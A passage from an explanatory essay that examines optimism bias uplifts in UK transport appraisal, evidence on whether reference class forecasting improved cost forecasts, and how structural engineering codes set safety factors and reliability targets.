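The 2020 data give each side some support. The median rail overrun is 19% whether the consultants measure it from the first business case or the last. They attribute this partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an early figure even after learning more. But the RCF80 falls from 121% to 60% as plans develop, and Oxford Global Projects suggests that major scope changes, which most projects avoid, may explain this drop. Bias may therefore account for much of the typical overrun, and scope changes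 for many of the largest overruns. Whatever the cause, a government can use past overruns to estimate the total for many projects accurately, as long as scopes keep changing at the same rate. The cause matters more when the promoter of one project asks for a smaller uplift.

### Current guidance for transport projects

In the Department for Transport's Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG), *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) tells appraisers to identify the project type and planning stage, apply the matching uplift to the base cost, and test how the result changes with other uplifts.

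| Project type | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |

These figures date from the May 2024 edition. The web page for the Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* indicates that a newer edition has since replaced it. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2024) announced one revision for May 2025, which would change the base year for prices and discounting from 2010 to 2023, and described it as purely presentational.

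The uplifts are means from the 2020 study, so a £500 million railway at the full business case now gets an estimate of £650 million. The figures for the two earlier stages seem to have weaker support. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, the study's international RCF80 is exactly 17 points higher at the outline case than at the full case, and 61 points higher at the strategic outline case. Such different classes would be unlikely to produce identical increases, so the consultants probably estimated one effect for each stage and added it to every class.

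The Department for Transport also requires a quantified risk assessment for any project with a base cost above £5 million. The project team lists the risks it can identify, estimates the probability and cost of each, and calculates an average total. *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs* (2006), the department's earlier guidance, applied the optimism bias uplift to an estimate that already included this allowance. Past overruns include the cost of such risks, so this method could count them twice. Since 2021, appraisers have applied the uplift to the base cost alone and treated the risk assessment as a separate estimate.

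In the department's worked example, a local road has a base cost of £24.60 million. The risk assessment raises this to £29.10 million, while applying the 23% uplift to the base cost instead gives £30.25 million. The appraiser uses the higher figure and attributes the difference to unidentified risks. If the risk assessment had given the higher total, this could have meant the road was riskier than the average project in its class, and the appraiser might have chosen a higher percentile or a different class.

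The uplift affects only the economic case, the part of the business case that compares costs with benefits. For the budget, the Department for Transport prefers the risk assessment. An uplift is also a poor guide to how far a project will exceed the money set aside for it, because the base cost excludes contingency, as the department explains in a note on its rail research. If a project has a base cost of £100 million and a contingency of £15 million, and ends up costing £120 million, it has an optimism bias of 20% but has exceeded the available funds by only 4%.

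Appraisers can use the whole distribution as well as its mean. In another of the department's examples, a road has a base cost of £95 million and benefits of £200 million. After the 23% uplift, the benefits are 1.7 times the cost. That ratio drops below 1.5, the boundary of a lower value-for-money category, if the road costs 40% more than its base estimate. About 26% of the projects in the distribution overran by more than that, so the appraiser can report a 26% chance of a lower rating.

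The department applies no standard correction to benefits, although the 2020 study found that passenger numbers on 132 rail projects were 25% below forecast on average. For a railway with an estimated cost of £500 million and benefits of £1 billion, the uplift on cost reduces the ratio of benefits to cost from 2.0 to about 1.5. If benefits also fell by 25%, the ratio would be less than 1.2. The department asks appraisers to explore such shortfalls with sensitivity tests, so the central estimate still relies on the original benefit forecast. It also recommends no specific uplift for operating costs, because it considers the evidence too uncertain. One table in the 2020 study even gives a 70% average overrun for roads, while another gives the same figure for rail instead.

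In May 2026 an expert panel criticised the uplifts in the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), calling optimism bias estimates "of little value" unless they differentiate accurately between projects. The panel wants cost estimates to reflect matters such as geology, permissions and complexity. The criticism is fair when ministers are choosing between two railways at the same stage, because multiplying both costs by 1.3 cannot change which offers more benefit per pound. The uplift can still change the choice between a railway and a road, or show that neither is worth building. Varying the uplift by geology or complexity would require dividing the reference classes in the same way, and the department does not yet have 20 cases in total for British railways.

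## Whether cost uplifts made forecasts more accurate

Researchers have tested uplifts in two ways. Some take finished projects, calculate what reference class forecasting would have predicted, and compare that with the actual cost. Others compare real budgets from before and after a government made the method compulsory. The first approach is easier, but only the second can show whether people behave differently when they expect an uplift, because the estimators on the finished projects did not know that anyone would adjust their figures.

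### Tests on finished projects

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two common techniques, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws random costs for each part of a project and adds them up, which gives a range of possible totals. Earned value management updates the forecast as work proceeds. Suppose a building has a budget of £100 million, and the builders have spent £60 million on work that should have cost £50 million. One version of earned value management assumes that the remaining work will cost the planned £50 million, and forecasts a total of £110 million. Another assumes that the remaining work will also run 20% over budget, and forecasts £120 million.

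Reference class forecasting had the smallest average error for both cost and time, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. It also gave the most stable forecasts, simply because it makes one forecast at the start and never revises it.

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reports that the test covered 56 construction projects, but *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), reports that it used data from a single project. Both could be right if the 56 projects supplied the reference classes and the researchers forecast only one project. In that case, the ranking of the methods could easily be due to luck.

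A 2017 follow-up by the same researchers on 23 construction projects gives a better idea of the size of the gain. They modified earned value management to give more weight to recent progress, and used similar past projects to decide how much more. According to Oxford Global Projects, this made cost errors about 22% smaller than with either standard version, so a forecast that would have missed by 10% would miss by about 8%. Using the same weighting for every project helped little, so most of the improvement came from matching each project with similar ones.

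*Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs* (Bayram and Al-Jibouri, 2016) used records of 420 public buildings in Turkey, 316 to build its forecasting models and the other 104 to test them, so that no model could do well merely by fitting the cases it was built from. Cantarelli and colleagues report that reference class forecasting generally did best with early estimates based on floor area. Simple regression and a type of neural network did better once designers had produced detailed plans.

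*Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (Sing, Kazeem and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, covers 33 projects in Hong Kong. Reference class forecasts had a mean error of −1.25% when set to be sufficient 70% of the time and −7.53% when set for 80%, compared with −17.16% for conventional risk analysis. A budget set for 80% is larger than one set for 70%, and its error is more negative, so the minus signs must indicate overestimates. Reference class forecasting therefore had the smaller mean error because it gave lower figures than a risk analysis that had been too cautious. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in a mean, and the method beat risk analysis on only 18 of the 33 projects, a result that chance alone would equal or exceed more than a third of the time if each method were equally likely to win.

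The Department for Transport's uplifts lack a published test of this kind. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 2020 figures as outside reviewers at the department's request, in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. They recommended testing the figures on projects left out of the calculation, and also wanted forecasts made since 2004 compared with final costs.

More accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasting would have prevented some loss-making dams but also led the bank to reject some worthwhile ones. The portfolio as a whole would have performed no better.

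### British budgets before and after 2003

Park collected data on 107 large transport projects, 39 in the UK and 68 in the United States. Each cost more than $100 million, was approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The British projects exceeded their budgets by 5% on average. For the period before the Treasury required uplifts, Park used the average overrun of 38% from Mott MacDonald's 2002 study, because the government had since disposed of its records of earlier projects. For conventionally procured projects, the average overrun fell from 47% to 4%. For privately financed projects it rose from 1% to 9%, but the earlier study included only 11 of these and Park's only eight.

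The fall from 38% to 5% is much too large to credit to reference class forecasting alone. The samples differ, since Mott MacDonald's included prisons, hospitals and a nuclear power station, whereas 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads. Mott MacDonald also found that optimism had already declined before 2002, which it attributed to better risk management and more careful definition of projects. If that trend continued, overruns would have fallen further without any uplifts.

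The baselines also differ. Mott MacDonald mostly used an early business case and left out contingency where possible, while Park used the budget at construction approval, including contingency. Mott MacDonald's average was 21% when measured from contract award, which is closer to the stage Park used.

Contingency alone could have a large effect. In the 2020 data from Oxford Global Projects, 202 British roads exceeded their base estimates by an average of 20%. If each budget had included a 15% contingency, the average overrun would have been about 4%. The roads in Park's British sample overran by 4.7%. The two samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that ordinary British roads with an ordinary contingency could have produced Park's result.

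It is also unclear how much of the contingency came from reference class forecasting. According to De Reyck and colleagues, in early 2021 the department advised adding only 3% to a road's estimate at the full business case, when the estimate already included a risk assessment. If Park's roads received a similar uplift, most of their contingency came from the risk assessment.

Raising a project's budget reduces its measured overrun even if the project costs just as much. Suppose a road is estimated at £100 million and costs £138 million. Raising the budget to £131 million cuts the overrun from 38% to 5%, but taxpayers still pay £138 million. The higher budget gives the minister a more accurate estimate before approving the road, but it saves money only if it leads the minister to reject a bad project or choose a cheaper one.

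*Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects* (Lundberg, Jenpanitsub and Pyddoke, 2011) examined 167 roads and railways completed between 1997 and 2009. It found no improvement in overruns since 2005 after adjusting for a change in price indexes. Without that adjustment, overruns appeared to have fallen, because the road and rail agencies had started using their own indexes in 2005.

The 5% average overrun is itself uncertain, because Park's British sample has only 39 projects and their overruns range from −58% to 176%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. An underlying average between about −8% and 18% would be consistent with the data. The large spread also means that individual projects' costs remained very hard to predict. Park included only completed projects, which leaves out those that the government cancelled and any approved after 2003 that were still under construction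 in 2019. The sample therefore underrepresents slow projects, which may well have had the largest overruns.

### The comparison with the United States

The American projects provide a comparison that does not depend on the 38%. Their planners used Monte Carlo simulation instead of reference class forecasting, and set budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the British budgets.

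| | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended share within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 39.7 | 27.2 |

Park concludes that Britain exceeded its target by 12 percentage points while the United States missed its own by 17. The American shortfall is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Britain's higher figure is not a sign of greater accuracy, because a perfectly accurate 50% budget would be sufficient half the time, not 62% of the time. With only 39 projects, however, that difference could easily be due to chance.

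The average overruns differ by 2.4 points, which is small given the spread. Park makes the budgets comparable by raising the British ones to the 70% level, which reduces their average overrun to −4.7%. The gap between the countries is then statistically significant (p = 0.03). For roads alone, which make up 88% of the projects, the gap is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

These figures are better evidence that American risk simulations were overconfident than that British uplifts worked. The two countries also differ in how they award contracts and approve projects, and Park has no American data from before 2003 to show whether the gap already existed. American projects overran by an average of less than 8% without reference class forecasting, so a low figure after 2003 does not by itself show that the British method was responsible.

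### Denmark's signalling programme

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a Danish programme to replace all the signalling on the country's railways. Rail Net Denmark, which manages the network, set the budget by reference class forecasting, and parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner in January 2009. In November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, its finance chief and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years the new managers said they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

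Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate. He argues on theoretical grounds that a network of people, documents and techniques produces every estimate, and that no estimate would be possible without the biased efforts of those involved. He concludes that a technique that tries to remove bias from outside is bound to fail.

One project cannot establish whether cost uplifts generally made forecasts more accurate. If a budget is meant to be sufficient 80% of the time, one project in five should exceed it, so a single overrun is consistent with a good forecast. A researcher would need many budgets set this way to find out whether overruns are more common than that.

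The Danish programme is only one case, but it shows that a budget based on past outcomes does not guarantee a successful project, and that cost overruns can be a misleading measure of success. A study like Park's would record no overrun for a project that used up its reserve and delivered less than promised, as long as it stayed within its budget.

### Estimators who expect an uplift

Estimators who expect an uplift can submit lower figures, as the promoter in the earlier example did by submitting 71 to win approval at 100 for a project that would cost 140. If the reviewer then updated the correction factor from that project alone, the promoter could keep the corrected forecast at 100 by submitting 51 for the next project and 36 for the one after that.

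Cantarelli and colleagues consider the reply that lowering an estimate to offset the uplift works only once, because the project then joins the reference class and raises the next uplift, but they doubt that this solves the problem if estimators keep adjusting. The reply holds only if something stops estimates from falling indefinitely. An independent engineer would probably notice an estimate of 36 for a project that should cost 140, though perhaps not one of 120. Uplifts can also be slow to update. The department's 2004 study covered roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and the broad update came sixteen years later, in 2020. A narrower study in 2015, also led by De Reyck, covered improvements to existing railways. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team produce the estimate and another apply the uplift, and that organisations reward accurate forecasts.

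Estimators may also respond in the opposite direction, by estimating too high. Lundberg and colleagues point out that people have a reason to do this when they expect someone to compare their estimates with outcomes. Builders who face punishment for overruns may cut quality instead, and the repairs can cost more later.

If British estimators had lowered their base estimates enough to cancel the uplifts, overruns would have stayed near their old level, and Park's 5% figure makes that unlikely. It is harder to rule out that they offset part of the uplifts, which would have raised the ratio of final costs to base estimates, before any uplift, since 2003. De Reyck and colleagues understood that Oxford Global Projects had studied how errors changed over time, and asked the consultants to report any trend.

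### Contingency that managers spend

Managers may also spend an uplift simply because it is available. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that a compromise could be especially harmful. If the data indicate an uplift of 40% and politicians agree to 20%, the extra money may be too little to prevent an overrun but enough to encourage people to ask for additions to the project. The usual response is to keep contingency out of the project team's control and release it only when a genuine risk occurs. The Treasury's practice of withholding contingency is meant to ensure this.

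Park's results are somewhat reassuring because the median British project finished almost 5% under budget, so managers did not routinely spend everything they had. They may still have spent part of the extra money. A road that would have cost £105 million with a tight budget, but cost £115 million with a budget of £120 million, would count as a success in Park's data despite wasting £10 million. The American median of exactly zero is more suspicious, since it suggests that some projects cost exactly what was budgeted. Their managers may have used up the contingency or revised the plans to fit the money.

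### Deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg doubted that the method could do much about deliberate understatement. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park in late 2015 that the outside view bypasses both kinds of bias because it builds the estimate directly from past results. Park sides with Kahneman because British forecasts improved in a sector where promoters have strong reasons to understate costs.

The evidence for this is weak, because Park did not measure anyone's motives. If the improvement was real, it could have come entirely from correcting honest optimism. Park points out that private investors have less reason to understate costs, which would explain why only conventional projects improved. But Mott MacDonald measured the privately financed projects from a later business case, so their overrun of 1% left little room for improvement, whatever the investors' motives.

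British uplifts are a poor test of Kahneman's view because they are percentages of a base estimate, which a promoter can still understate.

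## Safety factors in engineering codes

Transport planners find out how large their errors were when a project ends. Structural engineers get much less feedback, because they cannot tell from a building that stays up how close it came to falling down. They allow for error in advance by making every structure stronger than its expected load requires. A safety factor is the ratio of the strength a design must have to the load engineers expect it to bear. The first factors came from experience, and code writers later adjusted them using measurements and probability theory.

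### The aircraft factor of 1.5

US regulations require an airliner to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, which is roughly the greatest load designers expect in service. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must therefore hold 150 tonnes without breaking.

In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace the safety factor of 1.5 to the US Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. They found no single derivation. Aircraft that already had a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, and the Air Corps wanted one standard for all types. The Air Corps chose 1.5 before it began using the aluminium alloy that a popular story credits for the number. In that story, 1.5 is the ratio between the stress that breaks the alloy and the stress that permanently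 deforms it, but this ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.85 for the aircraft materials of the time.

A good flying record shows that a safety factor of 1.5 was enough, but not whether 1.4 would have been enough too. Spacecraft engineers settled on 1.4, which came from an Air Force study of the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. The study paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, and NASA's programmes later reduced the 1.1 to 1.0.

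A lower safety factor saves weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that going from 1.5 to 1.4 makes an aircraft's structure 4% lighter, and going to 1.25 makes it 10.5% lighter. They also estimate the added risk with a simple model that assumes loads follow a normal distribution and every airframe has exactly the required strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations above an average of zero, a load must reach 4.5 standard deviations to break an airframe with a factor of 1.5, but only 4.2 with a factor of 1.4. The lower factor raises the probability of failure from about 3 in a million to 13 in a million. The model leaves out much that affects real reliability, but it shows that a small change in the factor can multiply the risk.

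Aircraft occasionally exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in turbulence well beyond its design limit, while in 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 survived a dive that subjected it to as much as five times the force of gravity.

### Separate factors for load and strength

Building codes also began with a single factor, expressed as a fraction of the material's strength. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report by Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes the American rules of the time. Designers could load many steel beams to 0.66 of the stress at which steel yields, a safety factor of about 1.5. For timber, the fraction was 0.2 to 0.25 of the strength of small, flawless samples, a factor of 4 to 5. These fractions reflected engineers' intuition about how much each material varied.

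A single factor gives uneven protection because some loads are more predictable than others. Engineers can calculate a structure's own weight, the dead load, quite accurately, but they can predict snow much less accurately. Suppose a heavy concrete roof and a thin shell roof have the same safety factor and must carry the same snow. A heavy snowfall adds a smaller percentage to the total load on the concrete roof, so it is less likely to fail.

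A single safety factor can be dangerous when loads oppose each other. Ellingwood and colleagues give the example of a structure whose weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side upwards with a stress of 500. The net tension is 100. If the material can withstand 200, the safety factor appears to be 2, but a wind load only 20% higher produces a tension of 600 − 400 = 200, and the structure fails. Engineers have blamed this problem for the failure of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

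Partial factors deal with both difficulties by adjusting each load and the strength separately. For a floor, the 1980 report proposed this rule:

φ × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

The live load is the weight of people and furniture, and φ is a strength factor below 1 that depends on the material and the type of failure. With φ at 0.85, a beam that carries 80 units of dead load and 20 of live load needs a strength of 151. A second beam that carries 20 of dead load and 80 of live load needs 179. The total load is 100 in both cases, but the second beam needs a larger margin because more of its load is uncertain.

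When wind opposes weight, the report multiplies the wind by 1.3 and the weight by only 0.9. The tension in the earlier example is then 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290, above the material's strength of 200, so the designer would have to change the structure.

### The reliability index

To choose partial factors systematically, code writers need a common measure of how safe different designs are. They use the reliability index, usually written β. Suppose strength and load are independent and both follow normal distributions. The safety margin is strength minus load, and the structure fails if the margin is negative. The mean margin is the difference between the two means. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Dividing the mean margin by this standard deviation gives the index:

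β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(SD of strength² + SD of load²)

The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the failure probability is the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean. For a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a strength with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15:

β = (150 − 100) ÷ √(15² + 20²) = 50 ÷ 25 = 2.0

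| Load: mean, SD | Strength: mean, SD | Strength ÷ load | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 | 150, 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 100, 20 | 200, 20 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 100, 5 | 150, 15 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.08% |

Raising the mean strength from 150 to 200 makes failure about a hundred times less likely. The last row has the same ratio of strength to load as the first, but its load varies less, and its failure probability is almost thirty times lower. A safety factor of 1.5 is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows how much the load and strength vary.

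The probability also depends on the shape of the distributions. If strength and load in the second row followed lognormal distributions, which have a longer upper tail, the failure probability would be about 0.07% instead of 0.02%. Engineers can seldom tell from their data which distribution is right so far from the average. Ellingwood and colleagues therefore describe a probability calculated from the index alone as "notional", suitable for comparing designs but not for predicting how many will collapse.

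### Choosing factors to reach a target

Codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970 and began to include them after 1985 (Vrouwenvelder, 2023, *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*). An American team based its targets on existing buildings. They calculated the reliability index for beams, columns and walls that just met the rules of 1979, and found values from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. Many common members had values between 2.5 and 3, which engineers generally agreed were satisfactory. The team set a target of 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes.

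These targets correspond to notional failure probabilities of about 0.13%, 0.6% and 4% over the 50-year period the team used. The team thought the lower reliability calculated for wind and earthquakes might be partly an artefact, because the calculation ignored ways that real buildings share loads among their parts. They therefore did not conclude that buildings were thirty times less safe in earthquakes. They kept the lower targets and left the profession to decide whether to raise them.

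Calibration means choosing partial factors that bring designs as close as possible to the target. For each mix of loads, the team calculated the strength a member would need to reach the target exactly, and compared it with the strength that a given set of factors would require. They looked for the factors that minimised the squared differences, giving more weight to common mixes. The weights were their own best estimates.

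The best dead load factor was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept such a low number and used 1.2. They also gave live load and snow the same factor, 1.6, to keep the rules simple.

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, start from a stated target. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, reports that the basic standard, EN 1990, sets an index of 3.8 for a working life of 50 years, a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target rises to 4.3 if failure would have serious consequences and falls to 3.3 if the consequences would be small. He also gives a simple method for turning a target into partial factors. For a normally distributed load or strength, it begins with the design value:

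design value = mean × (1 − α × β × V)

V is a variable's standard deviation divided by its mean. The sensitivity factor α, between −1 and 1, reflects how much of the total uncertainty comes from that variable. Suppose V is 0.10 for strength and 0.20 for load, and α is 0.8 for strength and −0.7 for load. With a target of 3.8, the design strength is 0.70 times the mean strength and the design load is 1.53 times the mean load.

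Engineers usually quote a material's characteristic strength, which about 95% of samples exceed. Here the characteristic strength is 0.84 times the mean, and dividing it by the design strength gives a partial factor of 1.20. If the quoted load is the mean load, its partial factor is 1.53. For a target reliability index of 4.3, the factors rise to 1.27 for strength and 1.60 for load.

A structure with a mean load of 100 would need a mean strength of 220 to satisfy the factors for a target index of 3.8. Its actual index would be 4.0, slightly above the target, because code writers choose values of α to suit many kinds of structure. Real codes miss their targets by more than this. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* examines a large set of design situations and finds that the average index generally exceeds the target, but the index varies widely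 and a significant share of designs fall below the target.

The target depends partly on economics. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of engineers, bases its recommendations on costs and benefits. Its *Target Reliability* recommends a reliability index of 4.2 over one year for a typical building, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. Where extra safety is expensive, it lowers the target index to 3.3. Over fifty years, an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 adds up to at most 1 in 2,000, so the Eurocode's fifty-year target of 1 in 14,000 is probably stricter. Vrouwenvelder criticises EN 1990 for ignoring the cost of extra safety and for not explaining whether its target is based on economics or on protecting lives.

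The American factors of 1980 came from the calculated reliability of buildings that seemed safe enough, whereas the uplifts for construction costs came from past errors. If the old rules were wasteful, the new ones would keep much of that waste.

### The ratio of tested to predicted strength

One part of the calculation does use outcome ratios. Engineers can load a beam in a laboratory until it fails and divide the measured strength by the strength their formula predicted. The average of this ratio over many tests is the formula's bias.

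Ellingwood and colleagues multiply a member's nominal strength by three ratios. One compares test results with the formula's predictions, another compares the actual strength of the material with its specified strength, and the last compares actual dimensions with those on the drawings. For a common type of steel beam, the averages were 1.02, 1.05 and 1.00:

1.02 × 1.05 × 1.00 = 1.07

The average beam was 7% stronger than its nominal strength. For concrete beams without stirrups, the steel loops that help resist shear, the overall ratio of actual to nominal strength was 0.93, so the nominal figure was too high.

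The scatter of each ratio goes into the calculation as well. For the steel beam, the coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) were 0.06 for the formula, 0.10 for the material and 0.05 for the dimensions. Since the errors are independent, the combined figure is:

√(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.13

The scatter can matter more than the bias. If tests showed that the formula overestimates strength, with an average ratio of 0.9, the structure with a mean strength of 200 would have a corrected mean of 180, and its failure probability would rise from 0.02% to about 0.15%. If the ratio also had a coefficient of variation of 0.10, the probability would be almost 0.7%. A code writer who corrected only the average would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

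These corrections have firmer support than most cost uplifts because engineers can test as many beams to failure as they can afford, under controlled conditions. Where they lack tests, they rely on judgement. For example, an engineer who believes that 95% of the ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2 can use a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Such a range may well be too narrow.

The tests also cover only parts of structures. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a finished structure, and that its true reserve of strength is generally unknown because most structures never collapse. Laboratory tests can show that a formula is wrong, but they cannot detect mistakes in design or construction, such as a designer using the wrong formula or a builder leaving out half the steel.

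### Gross human error

Human error causes most structural failures. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of failures to it. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (Ellingwood, 1987) likewise attributes most failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use, rather than to random variation in loads and materials. Partial factors are calibrated only to that random variation, and the JCSS states that its targets do not cover failures due to human error or ignorance.

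The percentages depend on what investigators count as error. Ren and colleagues complain that many investigations stop once they have found someone to blame, without asking whether a tight budget or poor planning led to the mistake. However, attributing those failures to bad planning would not bring them within the calculation, because the calculation leaves out bad planning too.

If the calculation is accurate for random variation but 60% of failures have other causes, the true failure rate is 2.5 times the calculated one, or ten times if 90% have other causes. Actual failure rates do seem to be higher than calculated ones. Calculated probabilities of failure for buildings and bridges are typically between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, while estimates of the failure rate of American bridges range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the calculated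 figures are notional and a single collapse can greatly change the rate for a rare type of structure, so it would be hard to derive a precise correction factor from it. However, some regulators do add margins to calculated accident probabilities for similar reasons.

Rare errors can cause most failures. Suppose one building in a hundred has a mistake that removes 30% of its strength, and the others have a mean strength of 200 and a failure probability of 0.02%. A building with the mistake has a mean strength of 140 and a failure probability of about 5%. The failure probability over all the buildings is then about 0.07%, and about 70% of the failures occur in the 1% of buildings with a mistake.

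Extra strength helps with a mistake of this size but does much less for a severe one. If the mistake removes half the strength, the faulty building has a 50% chance of failing and the overall probability of failure is 0.52%. Making every building 10% stronger lowers this to about 0.33%, while catching half of the mistakes lowers it to 0.27% without adding any material. This supports the view of the engineer D. E. Allen, quoted by Ren and colleagues, that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Thorburn and MacArthur went further, arguing that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk, which is gross error.

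Engineers mostly deal with errors by means other than safety factors. Vrouwenvelder lists quality assurance, such as independent checks of the design, and robustness, which means that local damage does not spread and bring down the whole structure. Robustness is useful because engineers do not have to predict the cause of the damage. Researchers have also built models that include the frequency and size of errors, but Vrouwenvelder wrote in 2014 that combining such models with reliability calculations in a meaningful way was still far away.

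Inspection can make a large difference. In the 1980 calculations, a typical brick wall had an index of 7.4 if someone had inspected the workmanship and 4.7 if nobody had.

In *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, Melchers (1995) calls the engineering profession's safety record excellent and the risk of death from structural failure very low. Safety factors, inspections and robust designs all contribute to that record, so it is difficult to say how much of it is due to safety factors.

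### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, the philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that probabilistic design should complement safety factors rather than replace them. In probabilistic design, an engineer calculates a design's failure probability and strengthens the design until that probability is low enough. They think probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways a system could fail and adds up their probabilities, is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and some dangers have no meaningful probability at all. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for those dangers.

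Their argument is strong because extra strength helps whatever the cause of the problem, even if designers never identified the danger or estimated its probability. Suppose they overlook something that raises the mean load from 100 to 130. The failure probability of a structure with a mean strength of 150 rises from 2% to about 21%. With a mean strength of 200, it rises from 0.02% to only 0.7%.

Some engineers define the purpose of safety factors more narrowly. Zipay and colleagues insist that the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the deflections they cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it does not cover poor design, faulty analysis or manufacturing mistakes, and that any failure it prevents in such cases is prevented by luck. A European space standard, ECSS (2008), similarly excludes "a lack of engineering effort" from what its factors cover.

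This is a sensible rule for designers, because once they use part of the margin to excuse a mistake, that part is no longer available for an unexpected load. Zipay and colleagues had seen engineers treat a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test a spacecraft structure. But the rule does not refute Doorn and Hansson, because the margin still gives some protection against mistakes that nobody has noticed.

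A better objection is that factors chosen without calculation put the protection in the wrong places. The American designs of 1979 had reliability indices from 1.5 to over 7, and extra strength in a masonry wall does not protect a weak steel member elsewhere in the building. Some of the margin is also hidden in the formulas. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), explains that codes use simple and often deliberately cautious models, which add safety beyond what the partial factors provide. TUM researchers want to measure this hidden safety so that engineers can decide how much material it is worth.

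Removing a safety margin that seems wasteful can be risky. Part of the strength of an inspected brick wall protects occupants when the inspection doesn't happen. A reliability calculation for an inspected wall leaves this out, so a wall with an index of 7.4 might look far stronger than necessary. Code writers can use probabilities to even out protection against measured variation, but they should check which unmeasured dangers a margin covers before reducing it.

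The calculation can't determine how large a margin to keep for overlooked loads and serious errors. That would require records of how often they occur and how much strength they take away.

### The second generation of Eurocodes

European engineers are revising the Eurocodes. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) describe the continuing debate over both the target reliability levels and the partial factors for loads, and propose a consistent way to calibrate the load factors.

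The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the technical basis for much of this work in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024). The report collects probability models for loads, materials and errors in the formulas, and explains how to calibrate factors from them. It also covers glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membrane structures, which the new codes include. Engineers have less experience with these than with steel or brick, so they can't rely as heavily on past practice to set the factors.

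The report discusses how to update the reliability estimate for an existing structure after inspections or test loads, and when to accept a lower target. An engineer who measures the strength of an old bridge can replace a general assumption about such bridges with evidence about that one. The new estimate may be higher or lower, but it needs less allowance for uncertainty.

CEN, the European standards body, describes the final draft of the new EN 1990 as covering robustness as well as safety, serviceability and durability. The Eurocodes already required that explosions, impacts and human errors not cause damage out of proportion to the original event, and in September 2024 the JRC published detailed guidance and new proposals on how to meet such a requirement. These robustness provisions address dangers that the partial factors do not cover. According to a JRC report on geotechnical structures,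 some safety provisions in the Eurocodes still have no explicit link to a reliability calculation.

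## Margins on calculated accident probabilities

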